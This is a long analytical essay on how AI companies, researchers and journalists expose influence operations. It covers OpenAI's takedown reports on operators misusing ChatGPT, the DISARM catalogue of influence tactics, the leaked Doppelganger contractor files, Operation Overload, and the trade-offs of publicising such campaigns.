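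One of the data centre operators' work reports discussed building trustworthy personas from everyday content, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice coordination. This suggests that they found these tasks difficult, and it is further evidence that software for keeping accounts alive would help operators more than another text generator. OpenAI reported these aims without much detail on how to achieve them.

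The kind of organisation behind a campaign also affects how much free software would help it. The data centre operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, and OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like a firm working for hire. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another case, in which the people promoting a news brand in Africa also made advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. Firms like these are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". They have some technical staff and limited budgets, so free software could save them money even if they could have written it themselves.

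All of this evidence comes from people who chose to use ChatGPT, though, so it would miss operators who run private models, such as CopyCop, which has its own copies of Llama. OpenAI noted in June that the Chinese strategy it had described earlier in the year emphasised open-weight models on local machines, and it could not explain why these two groups had used an American service. Takedown reports are good evidence of what operators ask a hosted chatbot to do, but much weaker evidence of what the most technically capable operators do.

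### What OpenAI keeps to itself

The omissions in the June report are typical of OpenAI. The report paraphrases the operators' requests without printing full prompts and does not give the number of ChatGPT accounts banned. It shows a few posts as screenshots but includes no file of account names or text that researchers could analyse. It does not explain how the company found the ChatGPT accounts. The October report has headings for each operation's actor, activities, internal reporting and impact, but none for detection methods or data.

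OpenAI was more open about how it recognised the fake accounts on X. It explained that the accounts had appeared in late 2025, had few or no followers and had quoted the same post within hours of each other. Outsiders could observe all of this for themselves, so disclosing it did the company little harm. Disclosing its own login records or the contents of private chats would reveal its methods and possibly information about other customers.

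OpenAI gave governments more information than it gave the public. It shared information on both October cases with what it called the relevant authorities, though it is unclear which countries they belong to or what they received. For its May 2024 article *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Dark Reading asked the company exactly how it disrupts such operators, but had received no answer by publication. OpenAI has since scheduled a public livestream in which its investigators would explain how they detect coordinated misuse, including work not covered in the June report.

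Private sharing could settle whether the Dark Clark operators were the same group as Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to it, but OpenAI could not determine whether they were the same. In July 2026, Lautman writes, the investigative group INPACT had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and for Claude, Anthropic's model. INPACT can't check those invoices against OpenAI's customer records, but OpenAI can, and they could work together without publishing anyone's payment details.

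Other companies' disclosures differ from OpenAI's, partly because the companies see different things. A social network knows how many followers a fake account had and when it posted, but not who drafted the posts. An AI company can see the drafting but has to search the internet to find out where the text went. Meta's figures give a better idea of the size of the networks it removes, while OpenAI's reports give more detail on what the operators were trying to achieve. Neither company gives outsiders anything as useful as Twitter's old archive.

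In 2025, OpenAI recognised from Anthropic's public report on an influence operation it had disrupted that the people behind it had also run "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had exposed in 2024. OpenAI thanked Anthropic for its "timely and detailed reporting" in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI could make the connection from the public report because it had its own records to compare with it. A university team with only the report could not have made the connection with as much confidence, so detail in a takedown report helps other companies most.

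### Can anyone check the reports?

OpenAI decides which operations to write about, and it has an interest in some of the subjects. It needs data centres, and in June it published a report on a Chinese campaign against them that had almost no audience. The report also covered accounts that had attacked OpenAI with false claims about stolen user data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* described the operation as having "achieved basically nothing".

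OpenAI said the campaign mattered because it revealed the operators' intentions, and stated plainly in the report that public opinion did not seem to have moved. It also acknowledged that people have real concerns about electricity prices. This is fair, but a reader who remembers only the headline may still conclude that opposition to data centres is Chinese propaganda. Some politicians drew a similar conclusion from X's announcement in August.

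OpenAI's choice of cases is not entirely one-sided, since the 2024 report included an Israeli operation. But nobody outside the company knows how many influence operations it banned without describing them publicly. OpenAI could publish yearly totals by suspected country and impact category, including these cases. That would reveal very little to operators and would let readers judge how representative the published cases are.

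Outsiders can check some of the claims. After the August report, Quiroz-Gutierrez contacted a professor whom the Burke Institute had listed as an expert, and she said she had no connection with it (*OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). Archived copies of the institute's website showed that it had published nothing before October 2025. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank and argued that third parties' use of its publications did not prove any cooperation.

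Reporters confirmed that the website misused people's names, but could not confirm that the accounts promoting it were Russian, because the strongest evidence is in OpenAI's records. As with Hamilton 68's list, an outside auditor could check a sample of the attributions, using only the banned accounts' data.

The other criticism is that takedown reports help operators avoid mistakes. In August OpenAI pointed out that the Burke website had called Germany's governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light. A competent operator would now look for that kind of slip. There is a little evidence that people connected with exposed operations read the reports. After OpenAI published, the Burke website replaced the food scientist's name on the migration study with that of one of its real authors.

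That correction did not make the institute more convincing, and most of the tips in these reports are similarly minor. The operators had already asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. OpenAI withheld the reason it first noticed their accounts, which would have been a more serious disclosure. Linvill thought the Dark Clark operators were caught partly because they used ChatGPT as a shortcut for internal reports. An operator who reads that remark might write future reports by hand or with a private model, and OpenAI would then lose the source of most of what it learned about that campaign.

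OpenAI said it published its June report to help companies, governments, civil society and the public recognise and disrupt such attempts. The October report helped editors, who could look for the seven fake journalists. It probably helped ordinary readers less, because they have no practical way to tell whether an invented author wrote an article on a small news site.

### How DISARM works

Takedown reports are hard to compare because each company describes operations in its own way. DISARM is an open catalogue that gives analysts common names for what operators do. It is modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of hacking techniques that security teams use to describe break-ins and plan defences.

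The idea for DISARM grew out of a workshop on hybrid warfare in summer 2018, according to DISARM Foundation's *A brief history of DISARM*. A volunteer group started the list of attackers' techniques that December and launched it in 2019 as AMITT, short for Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques. AMITT later merged with another framework, SP!CE, to form DISARM, which the DISARM Foundation now maintains. DISARM's data works with STIX, the format the EU's diplomatic service uses to record incidents.

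DISARM Red, one of two lists, covers what operators do and is divided into four phases called plan, prepare, execute and assess. Each phase contains tactics, which are broad aims, and each tactic contains techniques with their own codes. Analysts in different countries can put the same code in their reports and later count how often it occurs, whatever language they write in.

In the Dark Clark case, an analyst could file the Social Research Center under the tactic "Establish Legitimacy", the forged audio clips under "Develop Content", the school events under "Drive Offline Activity" and the reports to the superior under "Assess Effectiveness". OpenAI's June and August reports contain no DISARM codes. If the company added them to all 30 of its cases, anyone could count how many operations used a false research institute and compare their ratings with those of the other operations.

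The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Blue framework* lists 140 possible countermeasures, arranged by the earliest stage at which defenders could use them. They range from educating prominent influencers to seizing botnet servers, and some are doubtful. One is hashtag jacking, which means taking over an opponent's hashtag with other material. A government that did this through fake accounts would be running an influence operation of its own. Another is "bombing" link-shortening services with large numbers of requests, which is close to a cyberattack. The list is better understood as a collection of options than as recommendations.

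Responders used an early version of DISARM during the Covid-19 pandemic, and CogSecCollab's *About the DISARM frameworks* mentions trials with NATO, the EU and several countries' disinformation units. The DISARM Foundation says the European Commission and the French government are among those using the Red list to label reports. Adoption also depends on non-specialists. Newman's *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards*, a study for a European research centre on hybrid threats, examined whether experts would find DISARM credible and whether government communications staff could adopt it quickly.

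### Whether a public catalogue teaches attackers

Anyone can download DISARM, including people planning a campaign. The *AMITT Design Guide* names disinformation responders as the intended users, but describes the catalogue as covering both attack and defence. The argument against publishing it is that beginners could use the ordered list as a checklist. Someone who had thought only about writing posts would learn that other operators first build an institution that looks legitimate, then arrange offline events, then measure the results. These facts may already be public, but as Ovadya and Whittlestone noted about research papers, harmless pieces can be more useful together.

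The main reply is that the catalogue lists techniques but gives little help in carrying them out. The entry "Establish Legitimacy", for example, includes no instructions for recruiting researchers in Latin America without revealing who is paying them. Experienced operators would learn almost nothing from it. The data centre team had already done its own study of Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendation systems and reporting mechanisms, which was far more practical than a list of general tactics.

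There seems to be no documented case of an operator using DISARM to plan a campaign. This is weak evidence, because operators' plans rarely become public, but it fits with OpenAI's findings. The people OpenAI caught were asking for translations, comments and reports, and they do not seem to have lacked ideas for tactics.

The comparison with security is only partly reassuring. C4ISRNET (2023) presented DISARM as following ATT&CK's successful model, but defenders can rarely patch an influence technique as they can a software flaw. The foundation itself also considers the Blue list less mature than the Red list, so readers currently get a better account of the attacks than of how to respond to them. Improving the Blue list would strengthen the case for openness more than restricting the Red list would, since copies of the Red list already circulate widely.

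Restricting access would also exclude many people who need the catalogue. Fact-checkers and small civil society groups are less likely than governments to pass a vetting process, and a shared vocabulary is of little use if only some analysts can read it. The maintainers could still be careful with new entries by adding techniques once they have appeared in a published investigation and leaving out step-by-step detail about how the operators avoided detection. A technique that only a private research team has seen, or that exists only in a simulator such as IO Factory, could wait until platforms have had time to look for it.

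## Doppelganger: whether public exposure helps the operators

The people who pay for an influence operation may take an alarmed takedown report as proof that their money was well spent. The best evidence for this comes from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of Western newspapers. Its main contractor's internal files leaked in 2024 and 2026, so outsiders can see what the operators did with reports about themselves.

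### The cloned newspapers and the contractor

Doppelganger started in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written by an FBI agent, describes how it worked. The operators registered web addresses that resembled those of real newspapers, copied their designs and logos, and published pro-Russian articles under the names and photographs of real journalists. Other links on these pages led to the real newspaper. Anyone who typed in the bare address usually saw a blank page or an error message, because the articles opened only through their full links. Fake accounts posted these links in comments, and the operators bought advertisements on social media. A second set of websites had invented names and posed as independent media.

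The contractor for the cloned sites was the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns. Ilya Gambashidze founded both SDA and Structura, the technology company it worked with. His notes cover at least 20 meetings with Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The FBI agent concluded from these and other records that Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, directed the campaign.

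### How the contractor measured success

The SDA counted what it produced. One plan set a quota of 1,000 comments per country per day, or 60,000 a month for France and Germany together. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an internal report in which the SDA claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day, from an agency whose records listed eight "commentators" and a bot farm operator. Software could post that many, but nobody outside the firm has confirmed the number, and it doesn't measure how many people read the comments.

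The SDA also set targets for opinion polls. A document on Germany defined success as 20% support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and 55% of Germans being unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for the sake of victory. But parties gain and lose support for many reasons, and the SDA had no baseline like IO Factory's to isolate its own effect. After the European Parliament elections of 2024 it still claimed "a serious success", though the same document warned that far-right politicians do not always support Russia.

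The affidavit includes a third kind of evidence, a document titled "Countermeasures by foreign agencies and organizations". It begins with the claim that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project", then quotes 15 publications. One is a 2023 report in which Meta called the campaign the largest and most aggressive covert Russian influence operation since 2017. Another is a Spiegel article about German officials who had found over 50,000 fake accounts and more than a million German-language posts in four weeks.

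None of the 15 quoted passages mentions how many people saw the material. The SDA chose the passages, so the original publications may have contained less flattering figures. At least one passage, from Microsoft, was about celebrities tricked into recording video messages, not cloned newspapers. The SDA may have run that project too, or it may have taken credit for someone else's.

CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), based on the leaked files, found that the contractor followed press coverage and the reports of Meta and researchers to judge how well it was doing. The habit continued. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe a second leak covering 2025. One file concerns the severed pig heads that somebody left outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris that September, and it ends with a long list of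 news articles about them. After an act of vandalism in Germany, one participant wrote to a Kremlin official, "Deutsche Welle is writing about us". (Many of the files have no clear author, so some may come from the Presidential Administration and not the SDA.)

The operators also counted views of fact-checks. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia* cites an internal report on a fake corruption story, which claimed 10.6 million views for the fake and 1.1 million for content debunking it. The comparison seems meant to show that the correction reached only a tenth as many people. This differs from treating fact-checks as free publicity, though both uses would look good in a report to a client.

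### Rid's argument

Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies the history of disinformation, wrote about the first leak in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (Foreign Affairs, September 2024). He argued that the campaign had achieved little with Western audiences and that its biggest boost had come from anxious Western coverage. The SDA needed to convince officials in Moscow that it was worth paying. It could not show them that it had changed any voter's mind, so a Western government or large technology company describing it as a serious threat gave it something to show them instead.

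This kind of evidence is persuasive because it comes from an opponent. Officials have good reason to doubt a contractor's own statistics, but Meta had no obvious motive to flatter the SDA. The officials also may not have wanted to examine it closely, because they had superiors of their own. A January 2023 note recorded that the participants had "reported to the President about the project".

*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 leaked documents. It found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because the SDA had used them to strengthen its own position. This supports Rid, but the evidence is not fully independent because it comes from the same leak.

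The documents show that the SDA collected alarmed coverage and presented it as a success. It is less clear that the coverage brought in money. The Kremlin was at war and might have kept paying for propaganda whatever Western newspapers wrote. Settling this would require records of budget decisions that mention the coverage, and the published accounts of the leaks do not seem to contain any.

### Fakes sent straight to fact-checkers

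The operators of another pro-Russian campaign sought coverage by contacting journalists directly. Antibot4Navalny, a Russian activist group, and the news agency AFP first described part of it in January 2024 under the name Matryoshka. In *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) then found a larger effort in which anonymous senders emailed newsrooms and fact-checkers fake videos, screenshots and photographs of graffiti and asked whether they were real.

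The operators first posted each fake on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites aligned with the Kremlin. Accounts on X then pointed journalists to it, and finally journalists received emails with links to the earlier posts. A journalist who followed the links would find the same story in several places and might conclude that it was spreading on its own.

Atanasova and colleagues collected 221 emails from 20 organisations and more than 250 fakes, dating from August 2023 to spring 2024. The accounts on X had approached over 800 organisations. In February 2024 a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one email with an assessment of the claims. The sender thanked the journalist and asked whether the work could be "seen by as many people as possible". An honest reader might have asked the same, but other organisations had received identical emails, which makes it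 much less likely that the sender was one.

The campaign's name suggests it aimed to exhaust fact-checkers, and Atanasova and colleagues think that was part of the aim. However, the 221 emails work out to only about 11 for each of the 20 organisations, which is few even if some emails weren't kept. The coverage may have helped the operators more. A news report on Nordot gives CheckFirst's count of more than 250 fact-checks that mentioned the campaign's false stories. That is roughly one for every fake the researchers collected, although some fakes probably drew several and others none.

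### What exposure cost the operators

Exposure also led to sanctions, which the SDA presumably did not want. EU DisinfoLab and Qurium, a Swedish foundation, investigated the cloned sites early on. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations over the campaign, including Gambashidze, the SDA and Structura. The US Treasury imposed its own sanctions in March 2024.

Those sanctions gave the Justice Department its main legal ground for seizing 32 web domains that September. The operators had been paying American companies for the domains on behalf of sanctioned people, without a licence, which the department treated as money laundering. The FBI agent supported the case partly with findings from VIGINUM, a French government agency, and the security firm Mandiant. The agent also used the SDA's list of press coverage as evidence, reading it as an admission that the SDA was behind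 the campaign. Researchers could have given governments much of this privately, but a published report can reach an investigator its authors don't know.

The seizures themselves probably cost the operators little. The affidavit lists prices of about $5 to $49 for registering or renewing individual sites. At those prices, replacing all 32 domains would cost roughly $150 to $1,600. The operators had also moved sites to new addresses before. Mandiant named four of their websites in an April 2024 report, and by September those addresses were dead and sites with the same brands and layout were running at new ones.

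Blocking by platforms seems to have affected the operators' daily work more than public exposure did. According to an SDA document, social networks treated mass posting of links to the SDA's own sites as spam and deleted the comments. The document recommended linking to real articles and influencers' posts instead. A plan for the United States called for "perishable" accounts, which the FBI agent took as a response to platforms removing the old ones. Platforms did not need a public report to take these measures.

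Sanctions did not stop the firm. Recorded Future (2024) found that the firm had been running a parallel campaign, Operation Undercut, since at least December 2023, five months after the EU sanctions. The second leak includes plans for 2026. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned another 49 people who worked for the SDA, including writers, translators and video makers. Being named may worry a translator more than it worries Gambashidze, but nobody has measured whether it makes hiring harder.

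The leak of internal files also caused suspicion and security worries inside the operation. Laine and colleagues report that Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official who oversaw the work, demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed-door meetings. By June 2025 staff were disconnecting webcams and microphones and planning to switch to Russian-made software for hiding their internet connections. Somebody was also reporting to Zakharova on Gambashidze's movements. Earlier public scrutiny had made Doppelganger's operators rush to secure their systems, according to a Bavarian state agency.

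This suggests that the effect of an exposé depends on what it reveals. A report on 50,000 fake accounts makes the contractor look powerful, whereas the contractor's own files show an inflated comment count and a client who does not trust it. Few outsiders get such files, so most investigators can only describe the campaign.

Operation Overload continued after its exposure in June 2024. That summer the operators added fake TikTok videos and magazine covers, according to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* update. CheckFirst's third report counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, more than twice the earlier totals. Some of the increase may come from more organisations handing over their emails, and the US election gave the operators more to write about. It is impossible to tell whether publicity encouraged them without a similar, unexposed campaign for comparison. NATO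 StratCom COE's *Counter FIMI*, a study of ways to disrupt foreign influence operations, found that evidence for most countermeasures is limited and that their deterrent effect is uncertain.

Exposure helped the people the campaign targeted. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers from Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia said the emails kept arriving but wasted less of their time. Staff at the Croatian site Faktograf took the first few for real enquiries, but learned to ignore the emails after fact-checkers warned each other and shared examples. This is testimony from a handful of newsrooms, with no record of hours saved, but the explanation is simple and plausible.

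### What exposure does to readers

Readers who learn about an influence operation may become more careful, or may start to distrust everything. The best evidence comes from research on misinformation in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) describes three online survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three interventions reduced belief in false statements, but they also reduced belief in true ones.

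News coverage of misinformation is quite similar to an exposé of Doppelganger, so the result is a reason for concern. But the experiments did not test reports about covert foreign campaigns, which also raise the possibility that the person you are arguing with is an agent. No study seems to have tested whether such reports make people see manipulation everywhere. Some politicians' reaction to X's August announcement about suspected Chinese accounts shows that this can happen.

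### When to publish

Critics of alarmed coverage have proposed several practices for journalists and researchers. The simplest is to report how many people saw the material, using actual views where possible instead of the number of posts or accounts. Estimates of potential reach are less useful. DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) put the campaigns' potential reach at 3 to 5 million users, a figure that a contractor could copy into a client presentation. A contractor could leave out a low view count, but a suspicious client could find it in the original report.

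Another practice is to avoid repeating the false story. A report can explain that a campaign accused a politician of corruption without printing the invented details or linking to the fake. This works for an article about the operation, but a fact-check has to mention the claim so that people who have already seen it can recognise it.

A third proposal is to publish only after a story passes a threshold. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), written for the research institute Data & Society, the media scholar Whitney Phillips advised journalists to wait until a story had spread beyond the community where it started. Reporting it earlier mostly introduces it to new people, which is an attention hazard.

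An example with invented numbers shows why a threshold makes sense. Suppose a newspaper's correction has 200,000 readers, and 0.1% of them, or 200 people, forget the correction and remember the claim as true. Suppose also that 2% of the people who saw the fake read the correction, a fifth of those readers had believed the fake, and half of those believers change their minds. The correction then helps one in every 500 people who saw the fake.

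| People who saw the fake | Believers corrected | Readers misled |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

On these numbers, the newspaper should publish only if more than 100,000 people have seen the fake. Nobody knows the real rates, and the threshold changes a lot with them. If only 0.01% of readers misremember the claim, the threshold falls to 10,000.

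Announcing an exact threshold would also give operators a target, which they could reach by buying views. Overload's operators posted the same fake in several places to make it look popular. A newsroom would therefore need to judge whether the views came from real people, which is difficult without a platform's internal data.

Reach is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm. The forged email that the Russian operators OpenAI identified claimed to have sent to schools in Lima needed very few readers to have an effect. Leaving pig heads outside a mosque is a crime and a threat to worshippers, so newspapers have to report it on the first day. In such cases a newsroom can still hold back speculation about a foreign mastermind until there is evidence, and leave out any boasts about the operation's success.

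For small operations, the alternative to public exposure is to brief the targets privately. Someone who finds a forged email to schools can call the education authority, and someone who finds a fake aimed at fact-checkers can warn them. This is close to coordinated disclosure, except that the people warned can only stop themselves from being fooled. Outsiders cannot check a private briefing, just as they could not check Hamilton 68's hidden list. A short public summary some months later would partly fix this, and the operation would be less newsworthy by then.

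### Current practice

Parts of this advice are now fairly common. OpenAI rates each operation on its impact scale but reports even those in the lowest category, so it states reach without applying a threshold for publication. *Nätverket Holiday* (2026), from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), gives exact figures for a partly AI-driven network of about 1,200 accounts on X with over 50,000 posts. These figures measure output, however, like the ones the SDA copied from Der Spiegel.

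The Overload operators spent the summer of 2026 targeting German regional and local elections, and two research groups wrote about the campaign that September. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, an overview by Meyer and Julia Smirnova (2026), warned of a Russian disinformation campaign against the elections. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) played the campaign down in its headline and pointed out weaknesses that could help people detect it. A contractor would find ISD's headline much harder to show a client, but could still report the article as coverage if the client only counts articles.

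EU DisinfoLab now publishes some of its work and restricts access to the rest. Its January 2026 report on attributing influence campaigns is public, but professionals in the field have to apply for the supporting material, including infrastructure data and the thresholds it uses for attribution. It also planned a private webinar to present the findings. This keeps the most useful technical detail away from operators while leaving the conclusions public.

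No organisation seems to have published a fixed threshold for reporting an operation. The private channels are also meant for people who already work on disinformation, so a head teacher in Lima would not have been on any of the mailing lists.
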